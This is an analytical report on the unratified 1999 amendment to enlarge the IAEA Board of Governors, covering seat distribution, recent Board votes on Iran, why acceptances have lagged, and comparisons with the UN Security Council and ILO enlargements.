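The table below divides each floating seat equally among the areas that share it. Each arrow runs from the present number of seats to the number under the amendment. The negotiators counted floating seats the same way in 1999, and South Africa's delegate regretted that the Board might get stuck over "one sixth of a seat".

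| Area | Designated | Elected, own area | Share of floating seats | Total now | Total as amended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 1 → 2 | 5 → 4 | 0 → 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Western Europe | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0.67 | 8 | 8.67 | 0.67 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 1.17 | 4 | 6.17 | 2.17 |
| Africa | 1 → 2 | 4 → 5 | 0.33 → 0 | 5.33 | 7 | 1.67 |
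| MESA | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 3.67 | 5.67 | 2 |
| SEAP | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 0.67 → 0 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Far East | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 0 | 3.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **13 → 18** | **20 → 22** | **2 → 3** | **35** | **43** | **8** |

The thirteen states designated in June 2026 fit the present figures in the second column. The fractions are long-run averages, since an area has a whole number of members in any one year. SEAP, for example, now holds one of the floating seats, so it already has the three members the amendment would give it.

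Five of the eight new seats would be designated, one each for Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, MESA and the Far East. Argentina and Brazil could both hold a designated seat permanently instead of taking turns. Ukraine and South Korea, which some members already had in mind in 1995, would be the most likely choices for Eastern Europe and the Far East. Kazakhstan could now dispute South Korea's claim, because it has joined the Far East group and Article VI counts uranium production. The choices in MESA and Africa are harder to predict. In MESA, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates both run nuclear power stations. In Africa only South Africa does, so Egypt, which is building one, might compete with uranium producers such as Niger and Namibia.

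Fixed quotas would end the small uncertainty about the Board's size but make the distribution of seats more rigid. An area whose nuclear industry grew could in principle win more designated seats under the present text, whereas the amended text would have to be amended again to give it more.

The amended text also lacks the bar on immediate re-election. States could then stay on if their area group let them, though a group with other members waiting for a seat would have little reason to. According to a factsheet from the IAEA's Office of Legal Affairs, the Agency corrected the resolution in December 1999, so the October wording may not be final on this point.

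### Who gains most

The campaign for a larger Board began in 1977 on behalf of Africa and MESA, but Eastern Europe would gain the most seats. By 1999, the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had added many states to that area, which still had only four seats.

Africa would still have a smaller share of the seats than of the membership. In 1977 it had 23% of the members and 15% of the seats. In the IAEA's tables of September 1999, Africa had 28 of 128 states, or 22%, and the amendment would give it 16% of the seats. The gap would have narrowed only slightly after more than twenty years of argument. MESA's shares would be closer, with 14% of the states and 13% of the seats.

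Africa and MESA together would still overtake Western Europe and North America on the enlarged Board. They now have nine seats on average, against ten for the other two areas. With the enlargement, they would have 12.67 against 10.67.

One of the 1999 tables estimates how long states would wait for an elected seat under Morocco's draft, whose numbers the General Conference adopted a week later. It divides the number of states in each area that have no designated seat by the area's number of elected seats. The table labels the result as years, but an elected term lasts two years, so the average time from the start of one turn to the start of the next is twice the figure given. The table below corrects this and applies the same method to the present 35 seats.

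| Area | States in 1999 | States per seat, Board of 35 | States per seat, Board of 43 | Years between turns, Board of 35 | Years between turns, Board of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Latin America | 20 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Western Europe | 24 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 21 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 9.1 |
| Africa | 28 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
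| MESA | 18 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| SEAP | 8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Far East | 7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Eastern Europe, Africa and MESA have the longest waits now, and their waits would shorten the most. Africa would then have the longest wait.

The figures for Latin America are misleading because they treat only one of Argentina and Brazil as having a permanent place. The other always takes an elected seat, so the remaining eighteen states share four seats and each actually gets a turn every nine years. If both countries were designated, those eighteen would share 4.5 seats and each would get a turn every eight years.

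Smaller states in the Far East would actually wait longer. The area would gain a designated seat but lose its share of a floating one, so these states would have slightly less to share. With the group's present eight members, the interval would rise from nine years to ten. A third designated seat would help South Korea, or whichever state got it, more than it would help Mongolia or Cambodia.

All these waits are longer today because the Agency has grown from the 128 states in the tables to 182. Across all areas, the average interval was about 10.5 years in 1999, with 22 elected seats, and would be about 13 years today even on the enlarged Board. A 43-seat Board would also seat a smaller share of member states now (24%) than the 35-seat Board did in 1999 (27%). The Board would need 61 seats to match the proportion that the negotiators agreed on, which was 43 for 128 states.

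### Recent votes on Iran

Iran's case offers a test of whether eight more members would change the Board's findings of noncompliance. The table below shows four of the Board's votes on Iran since November 2024. The meetings were closed, so the totals come from diplomats.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | With eight more votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Censured Iran for failing to cooperate | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 19–11 |
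| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 19–11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 21–11 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 23–11 |

The first count comes from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), the second from DW, the third from Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) and the fourth from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association dates the finding of noncompliance to June 2026, but in that month's resolution the Board only regretted that Iran had not remedied the noncompliance it had found a year earlier.

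For June 2025 the votes of individual states are known. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025), a news report, lists them all, and they divide by area as follows:

| Area | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
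| Africa | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| MESA | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SEAP | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Far East | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **3** | **11** | **2** |

Western Europe and North America voted as a bloc and supplied ten of the 19 votes in favour. In MESA, Iran's own area, no member voted for or against the finding; India, Pakistan and Bangladesh all abstained. In Africa, only Morocco voted in favour and only Burkina Faso against. Russia and China cast the other two votes against.

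Paraguay and Venezuela had no voting rights that day, so Latin America had four votes from its six seats. The area lost two votes, which is more than the half seat it would gain from the amendment.

For the two votes of 2026, diplomats named only the opponents (Russia, China and Niger). But under the quotas, Western Europe, North America and Eastern Europe without Russia had thirteen seats, so at least ten of the 23 votes to report Iran in September came from other areas. In June 2025, seven had. Support for action against Iran had therefore spread, and it grew between June and September 2026 even though the Board's membership did not change.

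### Which votes could go the other way

If the Board had had 43 members in June 2025 and all eight additional members had voted against the finding, it would still have passed by 19 votes to 11. Eight more votes against can defeat a resolution only if it would otherwise pass by eight votes or fewer, since a tie is not a majority. All four resolutions listed above passed by at least sixteen.

The assumption is also far too pessimistic about the sponsors' prospects. Only North America and Western Europe voted as blocs in June 2025, and the areas that would gain most, apart from Eastern Europe, mainly abstained. If each area had kept the same voting proportions with its amended number of seats, about 22 members would have voted for and four against, with fifteen abstaining. Support would have fallen from 54% to 51% of the whole Board, but the lead would have grown by about two votes. The estimate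 slightly exaggerates the opposition because it scales up Russia's and China's single votes along with their areas' seats.

Enlargement could have changed the result of the June 2025 vote if all eleven abstaining states had voted no. In that case, the Board of 35 would still have found Iran in noncompliance, by 19 votes to 14, but on a Board of 43 with eight more opponents, the motion would have lost by 19 to 22. How the abstaining states vote therefore matters more than the number of seats. They have little reason to vote no while abstaining lets them avoid a quarrel with either side, but they could do so if the case were weaker or the accused state had more allies.

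The 23 members that supported the September 2026 referral would have been a majority of a 43-seat Board, so it would have passed even if every other member, including the one in arrears, had voted against it.

Ordinary elections can change the Board more than enlargement would. The General Conference fills eleven seats every September, while the amendment would add eight. Even so, an election does not necessarily change the outcome of a vote. After the 2025 election, Niger replaced Burkina Faso as the only African opponent, and the number of votes against stayed at three.

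A larger Board could have more effect on the amount of the budget, where the West still has a blocking third. Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand together hold twelve seats, exactly the number needed to block. On a Board of 43, blocking would take fifteen votes, and these states would have only fourteen even if Western Europe held both of the floating seats open to it and New Zealand was on the Board.

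In the 1980s, that would have taken away the West's veto. Today the West would probably get the missing vote from Eastern Europe, since Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia, all EU members, now represent that area alongside Russia. The change would matter most if a dispute divided the EU, or if its eastern members wanted a different budget from its western ones.

### Legitimacy and speed

According to the IAEA's legal office, the amendment is meant to give member states more opportunities to serve on the Board. It would shorten the wait for a seat in Eastern Europe, Africa and MESA. More governments would take part in judging the inspectors' findings, and a state would less often face an adverse decision from a Board with only a few members from its region. Iran's region had three of the 35 votes in June 2025 and would have had at least five of 43.

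But the amendment would also raise the share of designated seats on the Board from 37% to 42%. Thirteen states have a permanent place in practice today. If the new designated seats also became permanent, that number would rise to seventeen, leaving 26 seats for everyone else instead of 22. Half of the added seats would then go to permanent members. Africa and MESA could avoid this by rotating their second designated seat, as Western Europe does with its fourth, but they would have to interpret "most advanced" as loosely as Western Europe does.

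Iran's complaint about "quasi-permanent membership" would therefore apply to the new Board at least as well as to the old one. More seats would not answer the objections to the 2026 referral either. The Arms Control Association reports that China, Russia and Iran argued in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter. Iran's mission also complained that the Board had acted without consensus, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. A Board of 43 would also have acted without consensus. Extra seats are more likely to reassure states that want a turn on the Board than to reassure a state under investigation.

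The main argument against enlargement has been that a larger Board would work more slowly. Mayhew recounts that the American paper of 1987 also warned of difficulty reaching consensus, higher administrative costs and scheduling problems. Italy and its partners thought a larger Board would make the chairman's job easier. The American view is more plausible for routine business. If every member spoke for five minutes, eight more members would add forty minutes to each agenda item. The chairman would also have 23% more governments to consult.

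The Iran case suggests that delays on serious matters have causes other than the Board's size. The Board reported Iran's noncompliance fifteen months after finding it, and reporting it required a separate resolution. The nineteen states that supported the finding could have passed that resolution in June 2025 if they had all wanted to, but the sponsors held it back during a period of war and intermittent diplomacy. In June 2026 they still left the timing open. As long as Russia and China vote against resolutions on Iran, the Board cannot decide by consensus, whatever its size.

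The governments that resisted enlargement in 1999 did not treat speed as decisive either. The European Union told the Board that it had originally wanted no expansion and could accept more than six new seats only under "very specific conditions". The United States would consider a particular proposal for eight more seats but refused to endorse the increase in principle. Eight extra members would take up the same amount of time whichever areas they came from, so these governments seem to have cared more about how the seats were distributed than about the Board's efficiency.

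A larger Board would also take more lobbying. Before the November 2024 vote, Iran's foreign minister asked his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan by telephone to block the resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran threatens 'decisive' response against nuclear censure at IAEA* (2024). The resolution passed, but none of the six countries voted for the finding of noncompliance seven months later. Five of them belong to Africa or MESA, which would together gain almost half of the new seats.

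## Why the 1999 amendment has not entered into force

The eight extra seats require acceptance by two thirds of the members and an agreed list assigning each member to an area. The members have met neither condition, and the reasons are largely separate for each.

### Acceptances and the rising threshold

Governments accepted the amendment at a reasonable pace at first. Dates the IAEA published in 2025 show 41 acceptances by the end of 2004, just over five years after the vote. The 1984 amendment, however, had entered into force in about the same time. Since 2004, between one and two states a year have accepted the 1999 amendment on average, and none did so between August 2014 and June 2018.

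The number of acceptances needed has kept rising because the Statute requires acceptance by two thirds of the current members. The last column of the table shows how many more acceptances would be needed if the threshold had stayed at its 1999 level of 86.

| Date | Accepted | Needed | Missing | Missing with the 1999 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 | 39 |
| July 2019 | 62 | 114 | 52 | 24 |
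| June 2021 | 62 | 116 | 54 | 24 |
| August 2023 | 64 | 118 | 54 | 22 |
| June 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 | 18 |
| April 2026 | 70 | 122 | 52 | 16 |

The figures for 2019 and 2021 come from the IAEA's progress reports of those years, and those for 2023 from the IAEA's *Amendement de l’article VI du Statut* (2023). The 2007 threshold comes from Mayhew, and that year's count is based on the acceptance dates. The last row adds Niger and Senegal, which appear in the Dutch Treaty Database.

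Between 2007 and 2026, 23 states accepted the amendment, but the number of acceptances required rose by 26. The amendment was therefore three acceptances further from entering into force in 2026 than in 2007.

The threshold of 86 is two thirds of the 128 members in the IAEA's tables of September 1999. Other membership counts for that year differ by a state or two, which would change the threshold by about one. Even with the lower threshold of 86, the amendment would be 16 acceptances short. If only the 1999 members could accept, it would be 19 short, because three of the 70 acceptances came from San Marino, Turkmenistan and Honduras, which joined or rejoined the Agency later.

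Growth in membership therefore explains part of the shortfall, but only because the newcomers have not accepted. The Agency has 54 more members than in 1999, which raised the number of acceptances needed by 36. If 36 of the newcomers had accepted, growth would not have added to the shortfall. In September 2023 South Korea told the General Conference that 49 of the 50 states that had joined since the vote had not accepted, according to the IAEA's record. South Korea found this regrettable, since the enlargement was meant mainly for newer members.

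Acceptance is also too low among the older members. Of the 128 states in the 1999 tables, 67 (52%) have accepted the amendment. If the newer members had accepted at the same rate, the total would now be about 95, still 27 short of the number required.

The threshold cannot rise much further. The Agency has 182 members and the UN has 193, so even if nearly every remaining state joined, about 130 acceptances would be needed. Acceptances have also become slightly more frequent. Six states accepted in the two and a half years after the General Conference called for acceptances in its 2023 resolution on arealess states, compared with two in the four and a half years before it. But even at the faster rate and with no new members, the remaining 52 acceptances would take more than twenty years.

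### Who has accepted

The next table covers the 128 states that were members in 1999. It counts Israel, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan under MESA, where the 1999 totals appear to place them, and repeats each area's average gain in seats under the amendment.

| Area | Members in 1999 | Accepted by April 2026 | Share | Seats gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Latin America | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.5 |
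| Western Europe | 24 | 24 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Eastern Europe | 21 | 16 | 76% | 2.17 |
| Africa | 28 | 10 | 36% | 1.67 |
| MESA | 18 | 5 | 28% | 2 |
| SEAP | 8 | 1 | 13% | 0.33 |
| Far East | 7 | 2 | 29% | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **128** | **67** | **52%** | **8** |

All 24 Western European states have accepted the 1999 amendment, most recently Belgium in 2022, although their area would gain little from it. About a third of the states in Africa and the Middle East and South Asia, whose governments began the campaign for more seats in 1977, have accepted it.

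Most developed countries have accepted the amendment, but most developing countries have not. The main exceptions among developed countries are the United States, Australia and New Zealand. During the negotiations, by contrast, developing countries generally pressed for a larger Board while developed countries resisted or delayed it, as Mayhew concludes.

MESA's already low figure of five acceptances drops to two (Afghanistan and Pakistan) without Israel, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which the area group had not admitted. None of the area's Arab members has accepted, although the Arab ambassadors in Vienna supported paragraph K in 1999. Four Arab states in Africa (Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia) have accepted.

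Dozens of African members have not accepted the amendment, and they could supply most of the missing acceptances by themselves. South Africa appealed to them in particular in 2023. Four of the six states that have accepted since then are African: Namibia, Burkina Faso, Niger and Senegal.

Acceptance also varies with a state's position on the Board. The table below uses the Board seated in September 2026, which Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026) lists in full.

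| Position | States | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated members of the Board | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Elected members of the Board | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Members of an area group, not on the Board | 135 | 47 | 35% |
| Arealess states | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| **Total** | **182** | **70** | **38%** |

The states with the least access to the Board have accepted the amendment least often. Western Europe accounts for some of the difference, since it has eight seats and all its states have accepted, but outside the region 44% of Board members have accepted, compared with about 25% of states off the Board. This may be because governments active in the Agency's work are more likely to deal with its amendments. Niger, for example, accepted three months after joining the Board, and Burkina Faso accepted a year into its term.

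Most of the likely candidates for the five new designated seats have accepted the amendment: Argentina, Brazil, Ukraine, Pakistan and South Korea. South Korea was the second state to accept it, after Malta. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which could also compete for one of the seats, have not accepted it.

### What the other governments have said

The United States, Russia, China, India and Australia, which hold designated seats, have not accepted the amendment. Neither have Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The amendment could enter into force without any of them, because each state's acceptance counts equally. It still needs acceptances from 52 of the 112 states that have not yet accepted it.

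Few of the governments that have not accepted the amendment have explained why, and some have publicly endorsed it. According to Mayhew, the United States has defended the 1999 resolution as the appropriate way to change the Board's composition. The United States and China both co-sponsored the 2023 resolution that called for acceptances.

In 2023, at least 36 governments voted for a resolution urging states to accept the amendment, although they had not accepted it themselves. The resolution won 99 votes when only 64 states had accepted the amendment, and one of those, Pakistan, abstained. Pakistan suggested concentrating on the co-sponsors that had not accepted it.

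The states that criticised the amendment in that debate did not give their criticisms as reasons for withholding acceptance. India said the amendment was neither an immediate nor a feasible way to help the arealess states. Russia called the amendment's prospects uncertain and did not want the arealess states held "hostage to the amendment process". Syria presented the amendment as the only remedy but has not accepted it. It also asked whether the number of Board seats agreed in 1999 still suited a much larger Agency.

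These statements do not show why the governments have not accepted the amendment. A government may oppose the enlargement, be waiting for others, or never have put the text before its parliament, and the treaty records look the same in each case.

### The budget amendment as a comparison

On the same day in 1999, the General Conference approved an amendment to Article XIV.A of the Statute that would let the Agency adopt a budget every two years instead of every year. This amendment does not change the allocation of Board seats or depend on an area list. It needs only acceptance by two thirds of the members, but it has not entered into force either.

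| | Enlargement of the Board | Two-year budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by mid-2023 | 64 | 61 |
| Accepted by June 2025 | 68 | 62 |
| Accepted by mid-2026 | 70 | 62 |
| Missing, out of 122 needed | 52 | 60 |

The 2023 count comes from a General Conference decision (IAEA, 2023), the 2025 count from the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025), and the latest from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*. The General Conference has called for acceptances every year since 2005. In 2025 the Director General added that yearly budgets take staff and diplomatic time that the Agency could spend on other work.

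Comparing the two lists state by state suggests that most of the delay comes from inertia:

| Accepted | States |
|---|---|
| Both amendments | 56 |
| Only the enlargement | 14 |
| Only two-year budgets | 6 |
| Neither | 106 |

Of the 56 states that accepted both amendments, 51 did so on the same day, so most governments evidently dealt with the two together. The 106 states that accepted neither include the United States, Russia, China, India, Egypt and Indonesia. Because these states did not accept the other amendment either, their absence from the enlargement list is only weak evidence that they object to the enlargement itself.

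Six states completed their procedures for the 1999 budget amendment but not for the enlargement. Iran accepted the budget amendment in 2001 and Syria in 2010. Both had recorded objections to paragraph K when the General Conference approved it, so they appear to have withheld acceptance of the enlargement deliberately. The other four, Australia, Ecuador, Kenya and Seychelles, did not speak in the 2023 debate. Even if all six accepted the enlargement, it would still need 46 more acceptances.

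The comparison is imperfect because governments usually handled the two amendments together, so a government that disliked the enlargement might have accepted neither. Some governments may also prefer yearly budgets, which give them more frequent control over spending. But more than a hundred states are unlikely to have quietly opposed either amendment for a quarter of a century, especially when so many of them vote for resolutions supporting both.

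The budget amendment has fewer acceptances than the Board enlargement, even though it does not depend on an area list. This also makes it hard to attribute the shortage of acceptances to paragraph K, although a government might reasonably see little point in accepting an enlargement that cannot take effect without such a list.

Governments can overcome inertia when an issue becomes politically important. Since September 2023, six states have accepted the enlargement, while only one, Namibia, has accepted the amendment allowing two-year budgets. During this period, the states that belong to no area drew attention to the Board's composition, and member states held an event to promote the enlargement at the 2024 General Conference. The IAEA has also prepared explanatory material and offered governments help with the necessary legislation. The timing suggests that these efforts helped, though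 six acceptances are too few to be sure.

### How few votes can block the area list

Suppose 122 states did accept. The area list would still need 90% of the votes cast in both the Board and the General Conference. The number of opponents that could block it depends on how many states vote yes or no:

| Body and turnout | Votes cast | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, every member voting | 35 | 32 | 4 |
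| Board, as in the Iran vote of September 2026 | 26 | 24 | 3 |
| General Conference, as in the 2023 resolution | 101 | 91 | 11 |
| General Conference, 150 members voting | 150 | 135 | 16 |
| General Conference, every member voting | 182 | 164 | 19 |

Gregorič's 1999 estimate of four blocking votes on the Board is correct if at least 30 members vote. His figure of about ten for the General Conference fits a vote of just under a hundred states. More states than that usually attend. Delegates from 150 of the 177 members came in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA General Conference attracts 2800 participants*. But many delegates abstain or are out of the room when the Conference votes.

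Abstentions make it easier to block an area list because they reduce the number of votes cast. The Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, a majority of 88.5%, so an area list with the same result would fail.

The four MESA members of the present Board could block a list if they all voted against it. The three Arab states among them could do so alone if at least six other members did not vote. In the General Conference, if turnout were the same as in 2023, the eleven Arab states in MESA could block a list that put Israel in that group. Israel's supporters could defeat a list that put it in a group it refused to join if they had the same number of votes.

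Later changes to the list face a stricter rule, which also requires consensus in every area affected. Read literally, this rule would apply whenever a state joined the Agency, because adding a name changes the list. A single objection within an area could then keep a new member out of it, as happens in area groups now. On a Board of 43, five votes against a change would be enough to stop it if every member voted.

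### Why there is no list

The members have never voted on an area list, and no government has published a complete draft since the chairman's 1997 list. Mayhew asked several states whether a draft existed. Some replied that even the existence of one would be too politically sensitive, while others said there were several.

If twelve states are not assigned to an area, the other 170 already belong to a group, and listing them would be easy. But paragraph K requires a list of all members, so the Board cannot adopt the 170 agreed names and leave the other twelve for later.

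Israel's place is the most divisive question, but a list assigning states to areas would also take away the area groups' power to decide which states join them. Under paragraph K, 90% of the voting members could place a state in an area whose group had refused it, because consensus within the area is required only for later changes. Syria in 1999 and Pakistan in 2023 both wanted the groups to keep that power, although Pakistan supports the amendment.

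The 2023 resolution is the best available test of support for assigning every state to an area. It passed by 99 votes to 2, or 98% of the votes cast, well above 90%. But it did not specify which area each state would join, so no group had to accept a particular state.

Even this result was less secure than it looks. Support would have fallen below the 90% that paragraph K requires for a list if nine of the 99 supporters had voted no. If all sixteen abstaining states had voted no, it would have fallen to 85%.

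Some of those supporters had stated conditions. Before the vote, Egypt cited the 90% rule and the requirement of consensus within the affected areas. Afterwards, it said that the new resolution did not supersede the 1999 resolution. Jordan also wanted any solution to follow the 1999 resolution. Their votes for the principle therefore cannot count as votes for a list that puts Israel in MESA.

The members can settle the list before the acceptances arrive, because paragraph K joins the two conditions with "and" and sets no order. An early agreement would show governments that their acceptances could have some effect. It would also give them a reason to resolve the dispute over placements while the new seats are still far off, although the delay makes the dispute easy to postpone.

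### Whether to complete the amendment or replace it

Governments also disagree about whether the 1999 amendment is still worth pursuing. South Korea, Japan, Pakistan, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all argued in 2023 for bringing it into force. Pakistan said the amendment already provided a clear path. South Korea compared the arealess states that had not accepted it to a patient who asks for a new prescription while holding the right medicine.

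South Korea's more substantial argument was that admitting the states that belong to no area group, while keeping the Board at 35 seats, would remove one inequality but worsen another, because everyone in the groups that admitted them would wait longer for a seat. South Korea has an interest in making this argument, since it would probably gain a designated seat if the Board were enlarged, but it is right that the waits would be longer.

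The amendment was written for an Agency of 128 members. Mayhew reports that some other governments call it antiquated, and that Iran's criticism of the Board amounts to a demand for a complete overhaul. South Korea itself urged members in 2023 to act before the amendment no longer reflected reality.

Russia and India wanted to place the states that belong to no area group without waiting for the amendment, and the five admissions since 2023 partly support their position. But when a group admits a state, the Board gains no seats, so admission cannot replace the enlargement.

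The amendment's age is a better reason to enlarge the Board again later than to abandon this enlargement. A Board of 43 would still be closer to the 1999 proportions than a Board of 35. A new amendment would need another two-thirds vote in the General Conference and 122 new acceptances, because the existing 70 apply only to the 1999 text. Members would also have to agree again on how to divide the seats, which took 22 years last time.

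Starting again with a new amendment would lose less time than it seems if governments really wanted the new text. The 1961 amendment gained the 53 acceptances it needed in sixteen months, while the next 52 for the 1999 amendment may take decades. But the amendment allowing two-year budgets shows that support in the General Conference no longer leads quickly to acceptance, and governments would be just as slow to accept a new enlargement.

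A replacement amendment could leave out paragraph K, which would remove the need for an area list. Two thirds of the voting members could approve it over the objections of the Arab states, as the General Conference did in 1970 over those of the Soviet Union and its allies. But the Arab ambassadors supported the 1999 text with paragraph K in it, and they would have good reason to oppose a version without its protections. Even if the General Conference approved the new text, their governments could decline to accept it, as more than a hundred others have done with the 1999 amendment.

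## How other organisations have enlarged their councils

Other organisations with growing memberships have also tried to add seats to their governing bodies. The United Nations enlarged the Security Council in under two years, although four of the five states that could have blocked the change had not voted for it. The International Labour Organization approved a larger Governing Body in 1986, but the change has still not taken effect.

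### The Security Council, 1963–65

Article 108 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations (1966) quoted when it certified the enlargement, is stricter than the IAEA's rule at both stages. Two thirds of all UN members must vote for an amendment, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Two thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the parliament of any one of those five can block an amendment even if every other state supports it.

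African and Asian states had pressed for more seats as their numbers grew. Their resolution called the composition of the eleven-member Council "inequitable and unbalanced" (United Nations, *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council*). On 17 December 1963 the General Assembly approved four more non-permanent seats by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. Schwelb (1965) calculated in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* that 76 votes were enough, since the UN had 113 members.

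The votes below come from the United Nations' *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) and the ratification dates from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*:

| Permanent member | Vote in December 1963 | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February 1965 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June 1965 |
| China | For | 2 August 1965 |
| France | Against | 24 August 1965 |
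| United States | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

The Soviet Union's allies based their opposition on the dispute over who represented China. The government in Taiwan held China's seat, and Bulgaria argued that nobody could lawfully amend the Charter until the People's Republic took over the seat. It suggested that members could redistribute the existing Council seats in the meantime. Albania, which usually spoke for Beijing at the UN, replied that other states were using China as a pretext. The United Kingdom made the more practical objection that governments could not reasonably be expected to ratify a larger Council before they knew who would sit on it.

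France and the Soviet Union appealed for more time. Ghana answered that the sponsors had gone too far to retreat. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) wanted the General Assembly to vote first and negotiate with the permanent members afterwards, when it would be clear what most of the membership wanted. The sponsors did this, at the risk that a permanent member would never ratify the approved amendment.

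All five ratified within twenty-one months. The Soviet Union ratified first, and the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told the Senate that Moscow had not explained its change of mind. Beijing had announced that it would not object to the amendments being made before it regained China's seat. This removed the main Soviet argument, but it may not have been why Moscow changed its mind.

According to Schwelb, France told its National Assembly that a more representative Council would regain prestige and act as a counterweight to the General Assembly, which France thought had taken on too much. The US ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, assured the Senate that the voting would hardly change. A resolution would need nine votes of fifteen (60%) instead of seven of eleven (64%). Schwelb thought this assurance too optimistic, because it assumed that France, the United Kingdom and the United States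 would vote together.

The permanent members gave up little in any case. They kept their seats and vetoes, and the four new members would be non-permanent and have no veto.

The resolution had also asked governments to ratify by 1 September 1965. About two thirds of the members had done so by mid-June, so for the last eleven weeks the enlargement depended on China, France and the United States. The United States ratified one day before the deadline, which brought the enlargement into force.

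A legal doubt remained because the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary regarded Taiwan's ratification as void. If they were right, one of the five required ratifications was missing. But they also noted Beijing's statement that it would not object, and the larger Council began work in 1966.

The United Nations used the same procedure to enlarge its Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) from 27 members to 54. The General Assembly approved the amendment on 20 December 1971. According to the United Nations treaty record, it took effect on 24 September 1973, the day the United States ratified it, again as the last permanent member to do so.

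### The International Labour Organization since 1986

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards and gives employers and workers seats alongside governments. Its Governing Body has 56 members, 28 of them from governments. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance": Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

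These ten seats resemble the IAEA's designated seats because the Governing Body itself decides which states qualify. Unlike the IAEA, the ILO requires an impartial committee to consider the question first, and it allows a state that disagrees with the decision to appeal to the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of all members.

The 1986 amendment would abolish the ten reserved seats and double the Governing Body to 112. Tractatenblad's *Statuut van de Internationale Arbeidsorganisatie* (1987), from the Dutch official treaty series, prints the old and new texts side by side. Four regions would share 54 of the 56 government seats, according to a formula that gives equal weight to three things:

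- the number of states in the region
- their total population
- their economic activity, measured by national product or by contributions to the ILO's budget

Governments at the IAEA never agreed on weights of this kind. The ILO's negotiators did, partly by limiting the formula's effect so that no region may have fewer than twelve seats or more than fifteen. At first Africa would have thirteen seats and the Americas twelve, while Asia and Europe would alternate between fifteen and fourteen.

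Under the ILO amendment, the regions would also take turns holding the two remaining government seats, so that states not covered by any regional arrangement can take part in elections "on a non-discriminatory basis". An excluded state would remain outside the regional arrangement, but the region would have an extra seat to accommodate it, so the region's other members would lose nothing. The IAEA has no comparable provision for its arealess states.

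The amendment will enter into force once two thirds of the ILO's members have ratified it, including five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. That means 125 ratifications, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland backs reform of International Labour Organisation's governing body*.

Ratifications came quickly at first. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* lists 66 by the end of 1989, but only 23 more in the next eight years. By about 2024, roughly two thirds of the membership had ratified, but India and Italy were still the only two of the ten to have done so, and the amendment needed three more.

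The ILO's 1986 Instrument of Amendment was still not in force in 2026. The Governing Body asked in March 2025, and again a year later, for a high-level meeting at that year's Conference to promote ratification, according to the ILO's *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment*.

Inertia is a poor explanation for the eight missing ratifications. In 1997 the Conference approved, under the same rule, an amendment that lets it abolish outdated labour conventions. When that amendment had only 73 ratifications, six of the ten had ratified it, according to the ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1997). By the end of 1997 the 1986 amendment had more ratifications, but only two from the ten. The industrial states evidently could complete the procedure when an amendment did not take away their seats.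 But the 1997 amendment did not enter into force until 2015, so inertia did delay the other members.

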